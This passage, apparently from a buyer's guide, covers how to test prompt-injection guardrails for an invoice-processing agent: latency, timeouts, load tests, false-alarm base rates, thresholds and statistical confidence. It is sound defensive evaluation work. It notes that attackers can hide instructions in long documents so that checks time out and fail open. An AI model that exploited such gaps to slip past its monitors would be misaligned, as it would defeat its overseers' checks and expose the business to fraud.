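A product that explains its verdicts can save time by giving the verdict first. *Protect* (2025) describes a guardrail that lets the gateway act as soon as the model has written its label, while the explanation arrives later for the log. The paper reports the time to the label and the time to the full explanation separately. A buyer should ask which of the two a vendor's latency figure refers to.

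Uber monitors its employees' coding agents with a system called ADR, which collects records from their laptops once an hour. ADR found hundreds of exposed credentials, but Li and colleagues report that the credentials had often left the company's network by the time an alert appeared. Uber then added a simple pattern search that runs before a prompt leaves the laptop and can block the prompt. Of the 212 credentials the search flagged, 206 were real.

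Checks can also come too late, after the agent has started to act. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on simulated household robots. When a small classifier called Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the instruction's text before the robot started planning, it stopped attacks after 2–6% of the time the same task took without a guardrail. When it checked the finished plan, it stopped them after 30–88% of that time. Guardrails that inspected each movement often took about as long as an unguarded run or longer, and by then the robot had already carried out part of the plan.

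### Detection within the budget

To combine speed and accuracy, the shop can measure detection within the budget, which is the share of attacks that the product flags before the deadline. Suppose a detector flags 96% of attacks given unlimited time, but has no verdict on 10% of attacks by the deadline. If the product fails open, meaning it lets through requests that have no verdict, all of that 10% gets past.

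How much detection remains depends on which attacks time out. If time-outs are unrelated to how recognisable an attack is, the product still detects 86.4% of attacks (the 96% it would catch without a time limit × the 90% it answers in time). If the detector would have caught every attack that times out, the rate is 86%. In the best case, the time-outs include the 4% of attacks that the detector would have missed, and the rate is 90%.

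These differences are small compared with the effect of the time-out rate, which the shop has to measure on attacks rather than on all its traffic. Attacks hidden in long PDFs may time out far more often than ordinary invoices. If 40% of these attacks time out, detection for that type falls to 57.6%, even if the overall time-out rate is still 10%. An attacker who notices this can deliberately use long documents.

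Uber's guardrail deals with this by rejecting oversized inputs before its detector runs, which affects 2.1% of traffic. At that rate, the shop would reject 84 of its 4,000 monthly invoices, and a clerk spending ten minutes on each would need 14 hours a month. That is more than the scorecard allows for all staff time, so the shop would need a higher size limit or a faster detector.

The alternative is to fail closed, which means blocking a request when the product gives no verdict in time. No attack then gets through by timing out, but some honest suppliers' invoices are blocked too. If 1% of checks time out and each invoice needs 40 checks, 33% of legitimate invoices are stopped. That is more than 1,300 a month, which takes up about 220 hours of a clerk's time. To keep stopped invoices within the scorecard's 1%, no more than about one check in 4,000 could time out, even if there were no ordinary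 false alarms.

An invoice can wait, so the shop can do better than either by holding the request and trying again. If a second attempt also has an independent 1% chance of timing out, only one check in 10,000 times out twice, and about four invoices in 1,000 stop. Retrying doesn't help during an outage, when every attempt fails, so the shop should decide for each action whether it fails open or closed. Looking up a purchase order might fail open, but a change of bank details should always fail closed.

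### The load test

A vendor's latency figure is usually measured on a lightly loaded server. Artificial Analysis discarded 20 warm-up requests, then sent its test prompts one at a time and timed all but one of the models on the machine that ran them. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it leaves out queueing, network delay and cold starts (slow first requests after an idle period). *Gate AI*'s figures also leave out cold starts, bursts of traffic and variation between data centres. At Uber, the guardrail's 99th-percentile latency rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds when the load went from 5 to 50 requests per second.

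The accounts-payable agent alone would put little load on any product. Even in its busiest hour, it processes 60 invoices with 40 checks each, which is less than one check per second. But if the shop also buys the product for customer service, a sale could bring hundreds of chats at once, and the invoices would share the same servers and quota. The load test should therefore include both kinds of traffic.

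1. **Use realistic lengths.** Take inputs from the recorded sessions, with the same share of long email threads and scanned PDFs. A test that sends short sentences will make nearly every detector look fast.

2. **Test from the right place.** Send the requests from the cloud region where the agent runs, and measure the delay in the application. The vendor's dashboard may start timing only when the request reaches the detector, after it has crossed the network and left the queue.

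3. **Start sessions on a fixed schedule.** New invoices and chats should begin at set times, whether or not earlier ones have finished. Within a session, each check waits for the one before, as it would in the real agent.

4. **Add bursts.** Run the normal load for an hour, then send three times as much for five minutes, and record how long the delays take to return to normal.

5. **Include cold starts.** Leave the product idle overnight and record the first requests in the morning. If the first supplier of the day has to wait 20 seconds, that belongs in the results.

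6. **Exceed the rate limit.** Find out what the application does when the vendor's server refuses a request. Some developers treat a refusal as an error and carry on without the check, which means that the product fails open without anyone having chosen it.

7. **Mix in attacks.** Make perhaps 2% of the inputs attacks from the replay set, spread over the quiet and busy periods. Compare the verdicts with those from the earlier replay, because a product might skip its slower checks under pressure.

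8. **Time allowed and blocked requests separately.** Blocking a task ends it early and can make a product look faster than it is. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one guardrail had a latency ratio of 0.96 on safe tasks, which seems to mean that the robot was faster with it than without. The ratio included tasks that the guardrail had wrongly cut short.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a product normally answers in 50 milliseconds but freezes for 10 seconds during a 100-second test. A simple test program sends ten requests a second but waits for each reply before sending the next. It sends nothing during the freeze, so it records one slow request among about 900 and reports a p99 of 50 milliseconds. A program that keeps to its schedule sends 100 requests during the freeze, which wait up to 10 seconds each, and reports a p95 of about 5 seconds and a p99 of about 9. The second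 result is what customers would have experienced, because they keep arriving when the server is slow.

The trial agreement's volume limit has to be high enough for this test. A vendor that shares its servers among customers may want it run at a particular hour, but the shop should still run a smaller version at month-end.

### Recent measurements

A thorough check can be slow. Li and colleagues timed ADR on 302 tasks from their own benchmark, which averaged 28.5 tool calls each. ADR used GPT-4o for a quick first look and Claude Sonnet 4 for deeper analysis, and took a mean of 18.5 seconds per task, with a p95 of 37.9 seconds. The first look settled 41% of tasks in an average of 2.3 seconds, and the rest averaged 29.7 seconds. These delays are acceptable for a system that works from hourly records, but they would exceed the shop's latency budget if the agent had to wait.

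In the household-robot study, Wang and colleagues compared more guardrail designs on the same tasks. They used 300 safe and 300 unsafe instructions in a simulated home, and disguised the unsafe ones with five kinds of attack. GPT-4o planned the robot's movements. The table shows how long each guardrail took per safe task, excluding the robot's planning.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Time per task | Attacks it never flagged | Attacks that ended in harm |
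|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 48% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 80% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | Fine-tuned classifier | Under 0.6 s | 40% | 20% |
| RoboGuard | Rules that a language model fits to each room | 7.6 s | 82% | 24% |
| MADRA | Several language models debating | 9.7 s | 22% | 13% |
| RoboSafe | A language model checking each movement against rules | 22.8 s | 7% | 6% |

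Slower guardrails did not always catch more attacks. RoboGuard took much longer than Llama Guard and flagged fewer attacks, though it often steered the robot to a safer plan. RoboSafe stopped the most attacks but also blocked 91% of the safe tasks, so almost any buyer would reject it. The tests used jailbreak instructions to robots, so the percentages are a poor guide to performance on invoices. The large speed gaps between rules, classifiers and language models are more likely to apply there too.

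A new kind of detector may narrow those gaps. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) reports that about ten companies released one within weeks of the first, TypeSafe's Jev, in September 2026. Bennett compared eight of them on tasks such as finding unsupported claims and choosing tools, but did not test them on attacks. The leading ones had similar accuracy but differed in speed, and most changed their answers when he asked the question in the wrong way. A company that writes its own question for such a model should test several wordings.

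In October, Red Hat published a comparison of Jev with its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026) presents the choice as one between flexibility and the combination of reliability and portability. Portability also affects speed. Jev is a hosted service, so each check has to cross the network, while a guardrail on the shop's own servers avoids that trip but is only as fast as the shop's hardware.

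*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a stateful detector that keeps a record of earlier queries and is designed to detect attackers who extract a chatbot's instructions over several queries. Over 1,000 consecutive queries with a maximum of 512 tokens, its latency averaged 33 milliseconds, with a p95 of 55 and a p99 of 99. It handled about 22 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for two stateless detectors, but gave much better protection against attackers who adapt.

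### Why these figures can't be ranked

The latencies reported for AdvGuard (33 milliseconds), *Gate AI* (a mean of 104 milliseconds) and ADR (18.5 seconds) are not directly comparable. ADR's figure covers a whole session with dozens of tool calls, while the other two cover a single input. Even per-input results depend heavily on how the test was run.

Hardware alone can change which detector is faster, so a slow detector on specialised processors could answer sooner than a fast one on an ordinary server. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its Groq 3 LPX processors run decision models up to 20 times faster than set-ups common in the security industry. For one 31-billion-parameter model, median latency fell by a factor of 11 and p95 latency by a factor of 26. NVIDIA sells the processors and would benefit if buyers accepted its argument that thorough protection may need tens or hundreds of checks per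 session.

Software settings also affect latency. Oblakov and colleagues measured a median of 14.3 milliseconds in one configuration and 32.75 milliseconds in another for the same model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

The test material can have an even larger effect. Li and colleagues ran Meta's LlamaFirewall on two benchmarks with the same hardware. It took 11.4 seconds per task on AgentDojo and 93.8 on their own benchmark, where the sessions were probably much longer. GuardAgent, another product in the same test, took about 10 seconds on both, so the speed gap between the two products depended heavily on the benchmark.

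*Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats detection scores as comparable only when the test conditions match, and the same rule makes sense for latency. Two latency figures are comparable only if they were measured with the same hardware, region, input lengths and number of simultaneous requests, and if timing stopped at the same point, such as the verdict or the full explanation. Most buyers will therefore need to run their own latency tests on the candidate products.

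### Detection against time allowed

The shop can measure detection at every possible deadline with a single load test. It switches the deadline off, records when each verdict arrives, and counts how many attacks the product had flagged after 50 milliseconds, after 125, and so on. This may slightly understate detection, because a real deadline would cancel slow requests and free the server for other requests.

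Here are invented results for a small classifier and a language-model judge, both with thresholds that flag 1% of benign inputs:

| Time allowed per check | Classifier: attacks flagged in time | Judge: attacks flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 22% | 0% |
| 125 ms | 77% | 0% |
| 500 ms | 80% | 3% |
| 2 s | 80% | 52% |
| 5 s | 80% | 89% |
| 10 s | 80% | 95% |
| No limit | 80% | 96% |

The judge's vendor could truthfully advertise a 96% detection rate, but the judge would catch no attacks if each check had to finish within 125 milliseconds. The classifier catches almost no additional attacks when given more than half a second, so a longer deadline would delay invoices with little improvement in detection.

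The shop can use both the classifier and the judge. Suppose one invoice in 50 leads to a proposed change of bank details. The classifier can screen all 40 checks, and the judge can take up to 10 seconds on the proposed change. Only 2% of invoices then take longer, so the shop can still meet its limit of 5 seconds for 95% of them. The judge would review about 80 proposals a month, which would cost less than $3 at the $0.029 per task that ADR's full analysis costs.

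The judge improves detection only by catching attacks that the classifier misses. If their errors were independent, the two together would catch almost 99% of the attacks. But detectors often fail on the same texts. If the classifier misses 23 of every 100 attacks and the judge flags only 15 of those, the two together catch 92%. The shop should also check how often the judge wrongly flags real changes of bank details.

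Many products send an input to the slow check only if the fast detector flags it as suspicious. This saves time, but an attack that the fast detector misses never reaches the slow check. When Li and colleagues removed ADR's fast first check and analysed every task in depth, the detection rate rose from 67% to about 80%, but the mean delay rose from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds and false alarms rose from zero to two. For changes of bank details, it is safer to select by type of action and send every proposed change to the slow check, however harmless it looks.

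The shop has to keep the share of slow checks small, since a 10% share cut the *BACGUARD* system's capacity by four fifths. The paper recommends limiting slow checks or handling them asynchronously. The accounts-payable agent can easily handle them asynchronously by putting the proposed bank details, or a reply to a supplier, in a holding area and starting on the next invoice while the judge runs. Neither the clerk nor the supplier will notice a ten-second delay.

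## How should false alarms and small samples be counted?

The shop's tests produce counts, such as 95 of 100 attacks flagged and 10 of 1,000 ordinary invoices blocked, which it can misread in two ways. Attacks are much rarer in its real mailbox than in its test set, so even with a low false-positive rate, false alarms can outnumber real alerts. A rate based on only 100 cases can also easily be off by several percentage points.

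### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a product screens a million items, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the benign items. That makes 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. Someone who spends two minutes on each alert would need about 336 hours to find the 95 attacks.

A perfect detection rate would add only five true alerts. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more:

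| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that detects network break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and ignore the base rate, which is how common attacks are. Axelsson assumed a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. With a detection rate of 70% and one false alarm per 100,000 records, 58% of the alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every break-in.

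Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep responding to alarms if half of them were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He also cited old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, therefore can't be carried over from a test to live traffic. The Singapore government's judge, described earlier, had a precision of 82%, but about one in six prompts in its test was an attack. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 0.2%. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because in the example of a million items, a product that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

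The shop doesn't know how many attacks it will receive, but it can work out what share of alerts would be real at one, ten and 100 attacks a month and check whether its staff could cope in each case. If the product blocks items automatically and nobody reads the alerts, the number of legitimate invoices it blocks matters more than that share.

### From false alarms to blocked tasks

An agent can need many checks for one task, and a single false alarm may stop the task. If the product flags each benign item with probability f and its errors are independent, it passes all n benign items in a task with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

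Liu's study reports false alarms both per tool output and per task, so it can be used to check this formula. The 97 clean AgentDojo tasks produced 339 outputs, about 3.5 per task.

| Detector | Benign outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

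The prediction is close for ProtectAI v2 but 20 points too high for Prompt Guard 1. One likely reason is that false alarms cluster. A detector that wrongly flags a certain format may flag three outputs in one task and none in the next, so the same number of false alarms stops fewer tasks.

Using the average number of outputs also makes the prediction too high. Suppose half the tasks have one output and half have six, which still averages 3.5. With f at 30.1%, the formula gives 30% for the one-output tasks and 88% for the six-output tasks. The average is 59%, below the 71% that comes from assuming 3.5 outputs for every task.

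When false positives aren't independent, the formula can also underestimate how many invoices stop. If a product always flags the supplier record, and each invoice needs one supplier lookup among its 40 checks, the false-positive rate per check is 2.5%. The formula predicts that 64% of invoices would stop, but all of them would.

The shop should therefore run whole invoices through the product and count how many it stops. The formula is still useful for judging a vendor's figure before the trial. As with time-outs, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check might stop a third of the shop's invoices, and the scorecard's limit allows only about one false alarm in 4,000 checks.

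The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' coding agents. At that rate, about a third of sessions with 100 calls would have at least one false alarm. But the session continues after a block, and the agent receives the reason for it and usually finds another way, so most false alarms lead to one retry. The shop's agent can't do this when the product blocks the invoice itself, because there is no other copy to read.

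### What the benign set needs

The main benign set should be ordinary traffic in its real proportions. If 6% of the shop's invoices are bad scans and 2% are in Polish, the test set should have the same shares. A random sample of the recorded sessions does this without extra work, as long as it covers a whole month.

Researchers often measure false alarms on prompts that are easier to obtain than real business documents. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a jailbreak defence on 1,000 harmless prompts from ChatGPT, including 100 role-play versions. Such prompts can reveal a defence that refuses everything, but they are a poor guide to how often a product would block real invoices.

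The shop also needs hard cases, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that most of its defence's false positives came from legitimate text with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. *PIDS-Bench* has 1,472 hard cases. Its researchers took 872 from public collections by searching for topics such as security and system prompts, and wrote the other 600 in eight equal groups that include security education, attack analysis and role-play.

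The strongest detector the researchers trained flagged about 1.2% of ordinary benign text, but 31% of the hard benign cases from public collections and 48% of those they wrote themselves. A simple keyword search caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the hard cases, which suggests that security vocabulary alone causes many false alarms.

For the shop, hard cases might include:

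- an invoice for a security course that describes prompt injection
- a bank's fraud warning that quotes a scam email
- an IT supplier's invoice that lists server commands
- a supplier's genuine change of bank account
- an invoice with hidden text that is only a leftover from the PDF software

SecureIQLab's false-positive scenarios could supply more.

The report should list false alarms on hard cases separately from those on ordinary invoices. Suppose a product wrongly blocks 0.5% of ordinary invoices and 30% of hard cases. With 1,000 ordinary invoices and 100 hard cases, the combined rate is 3.2%. With 500 hard cases it is 10.3%, although the product hasn't changed. Neither combined rate can be used to estimate how many invoices the product would wrongly block in a normal month.

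Some of the hard cases should come from real mail. *PIDS-Bench* reports that after its detectors were trained on extra hard cases its researchers had written, false alarms almost disappeared on similar cases but remained common on public ones. A vendor that tunes its product on the buyer's invented examples could get the same misleading improvement.

The shop can count detections more strictly by using the clean copies of attacked invoices described in the section on replay. If the product flags both an attacked invoice and its clean copy, it probably didn't recognise the attack, so the shop can report how many attacks the product flagged while letting the clean copy through.

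False alarms can also add up across detectors. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, found that combining detectors produced a false-positive rate almost equal to the sum of their individual rates, because each one flagged different harmless text. If the shop blocks anything flagged by either its classifier or its judge, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, it should expect to block nearly 2% of that text.

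### Setting the threshold on one set and testing it on another

A threshold usually performs worse on new data than on the data used to choose it. *PVDetector* (2026) follows the right basic procedure by setting each detector's threshold so that at most 1% of 100 random benign queries raise an alarm, then measuring performance on the remaining samples.

One hundred benign queries are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Their scores divide the scale into 101 gaps, and on average each gap will contain one in 101 future benign scores. The lowest threshold that flags only one of the 100 queries is the second-highest score, which has two gaps above it. This threshold will therefore flag about 2% of new benign queries on average, twice the target. With 1,000 queries and ten allowed false alarms, the expected rate is 1.1%.

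Liu saw this instability with the Llama judge. The test used 585 benign outputs from AgentDojo, so about five of them determined the 1% threshold. The judge caught 55% of the injections, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 27% to 75% because the threshold shifted with a few high-scoring benign outputs.

The shop could set its thresholds like this:

1. **Split the ordinary invoices into a tuning set and a test set of 1,000 each.** Keep all of a supplier's invoices in the same set, because they look alike. If possible, take the test set from a later month.
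2. **Record the highest score for each tuning invoice.** The product blocks an invoice if any of its 40 checks exceeds the threshold, so only the highest score matters.
3. **Choose the threshold that five of the 1,000 tuning invoices exceed.** This aims for about 0.6% on new invoices and leaves some room below the 1% limit.
4. **Fix the threshold and run the test set once.** If the shop adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, it needs a new test set.

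If a product uses different thresholds for different kinds of check, the shop has to set them together, because a false alarm from any one check can stop the invoice.

Trials should compare products at similar false-positive rates rather than at the same threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one detector may mean something different from 0.8 from another. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that a detector may usually score attacks above benign text and still leave many attacks below the strict threshold that a business needs.

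The shop should also reset the threshold after a major update. In *PIDS-Bench*, five training runs of the same detector on the same data produced best thresholds ranging from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions performed similarly at their own best thresholds, but a customer who kept the old threshold after an update could have had far more false alarms or missed attacks.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't fix every false-alarm problem. On the hard cases in *PIDS-Bench*, one version of the detector gave a third of the harmless texts a score of 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to let those texts through would also let through many attacks.

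### How much can 100 attacks show?

If a product flags 95 of 100 attacks, its true detection rate on attacks of that kind could be above or below 95%. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain that rate. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that calculates such intervals, including the Wilson interval, which works well for rates close to 0% or 100%.

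The Wilson interval is 89% to 98% for 95 out of 100, and 93% to 99% for 98 out of 100. These ranges overlap so much that the shop would have little reason to prefer the second product.

This uncertainty also affects the pass marks. The example scorecard allowed at most one false bank account in 100 attacks. A product that lets through 1% in the long run would fail that test about 26% of the time through bad luck, and one that lets through 3% would pass about 19% of the time. Nine blocked invoices in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate of 0.5% to 1.7%, and 11 with 0.6% to 2.0%. The shop can keep its hard limits but has good reason to retest a near miss on fresh cases.

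Small samples are sometimes unavoidable. In Anthropic's test of its early classifier, the most realistic set contained only 52 dangerous actions, because agents had to attempt them in real sessions before anyone could record them. The classifier missed 17% of these, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%. Anthropic was right to keep the two results separate, because the much larger synthetic set would have dominated a combined average.

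**The rule of three** covers the case in which nothing goes wrong. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a product misses none of n attacks in a trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on its long-run miss rate is about 3/n when n is large. A product that misses none of 100 attacks could therefore still miss up to about 3% in the long run. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1% misses would take about 300 attacks without a miss.

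The same rule applies to false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test of coding agents, reports zero false positives for every model in every run, but it has only ten benign samples. The rule is a rough approximation for so few cases, but the exact upper limit on the false-positive rate is still 26%.

These calculations don't account for differences between the test and real life. If the shop's attacks are easier than a criminal's, a larger sample makes the result more precise only for those easier attacks.

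### Repeated runs and attack families

In the commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. Anthropic reports that the testers, Trajectory Labs, ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Runs of the same scenario are not independent, because if the model detects the trick once, it will probably do so every time. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4% only if all 720 attempts were independent.

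Counting by scenario gives an upper limit of 3/72, or about 4%. One scenario in 25 might always succeed, and the 72 tested might have happened to include none of those. The 0.4% figure would be right only if all scenarios were equally difficult and each run's result depended only on chance.

Repeated runs can reduce some of the noise in the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the noise that comes from the choice of test questions from the noise that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Repetition reduces only the second. In his example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, running every question twice cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs of each attack, the shop will usually learn more from new attacks.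 Miller also advises against making a model less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test.

Attacks that share a template cause the same problem as repeated runs. Suppose the shop has 200 attacks in 40 families of five. If the product always catches or misses a whole family together, the shop really has 40 independent results. If the results within families have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attacks are worth about 67, according to the usual formula:

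effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of attacks, m is the family size and r is the correlation. With a measured detection rate of 95%, the margin of error rises from about 3 percentage points to 5.

Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

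The shop can calculate a confidence interval without estimating the correlation. A program draws 40 families at random from the 40 available, allowing repeats and keeping all runs of an attack with its family. It then calculates the detection rate across all the attacks in the chosen families. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Chandrahas's library includes this method.

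Benign invoices also fall into families, such as those from the same supplier. If a product blocks 20 of the 1,000 invoices and 18 of those come from one supplier, the shop should group the invoices by supplier before calculating the interval. A single exception might also remove most of the false alarms.

### How many attacks does a comparison need?

Suppose one product truly detects 95% of attacks and another 98%. The shop wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, which is the usual meaning of "80% power", and accepts a 5% risk of finding one when the products are equal. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to two separate sets of attacks, gives:

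n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.02) / 0.03² ≈ 585 attacks per product

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and 80% power. The middle term measures how much the results vary, and 0.03 is the difference the shop wants to detect. With 200 attacks per product, the shop could reliably distinguish 95% only from about 87% or lower.

Running the same attacks through both products can reduce this number, because only attacks that one product catches and the other misses count in the comparison. About 254 attacks are enough if the other product also misses every attack that the better one misses, but the shop still needs about 585 if their misses are unrelated. Most pairs of products will fall between these figures, since some attacks are hard for every detector.

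McNemar's test, which Chandrahas's library includes, does this comparison. It calculates the probability of such an uneven split in the disagreements if the products were equally good. If the products disagree on six attacks and the same one catches all six, the probability is about 3%. With five out of five it is 6%, so a set of attacks needs to produce at least six disagreements to give a significant result at the usual 5% level.

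In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. This paired difference is so large that no reasonable statistical method would reverse the result.

Comparing more products makes a false "significant" difference more likely. Five products make ten pairs, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 40%. Chandrahas reanalysed nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant. The shop will have far fewer attacks than that test had questions, so it should treat neighbouring products with close scores as tied.

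### A results page for two products

The table shows invented results for two products on the accounts-payable agent. The shop used 200 attacks, each from a different family, and ran the same cases through both products. It calculated the 95% confidence intervals (in brackets) as if the invoices were independent too. The monthly figures assume 4,000 invoices, four attacks, and ten minutes of a clerk's time for each honest invoice blocked.

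| Measure | Product M | Product N |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged (of 200) | 196, or 98% (95–99%) | 190, or 95% (91–97%) |
| Attacks that only this product flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks that achieved their goal (50 without a product) | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary invoices blocked (of 1,000) | 38, or 3.8% (2.8–5.2%) | 6, or 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) |
| Hard benign cases blocked (of 200) | 62, or 31% (25–38%) | 18, or 9% (6–14%) |
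| Honest invoices blocked per month | 152 | 24 |
| Clerk's time per month | 25 hours | 4 hours |
| Share of blocked invoices that are attacks | About 1 in 40 | About 1 in 7 |
| Attacks flagged when the product blocks 0.6% of ordinary invoices (of 200) | 171, or 86% (80–90%) | 190, or 95% (91–97%) |

Product N is the better purchase, even though M has the higher detection rate. The products disagreed on only ten attacks, of which M caught eight and N caught two. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. M also raised more false alarms, and that difference is far too large to be luck. M exceeds the shop's scorecard limits of ten blocked tasks in 1,000 and ten hours of staff time a month.

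Even if M's three-point lead is real, M would flag only one more attack than N about every eight months. In that time, it would also block more than 1,000 additional honest invoices and take up about 180 more hours of the clerk's time. Most of the extra attacks it flagged would have failed anyway, because only a quarter of attacks succeed with no product in place.

Raising M's threshold until it blocks as few ordinary invoices as N doesn't solve the problem, because M then catches fewer attacks than N does (last row). A company that could lose millions to a single attack might still choose M at its original threshold and hire someone to release the blocked invoices.
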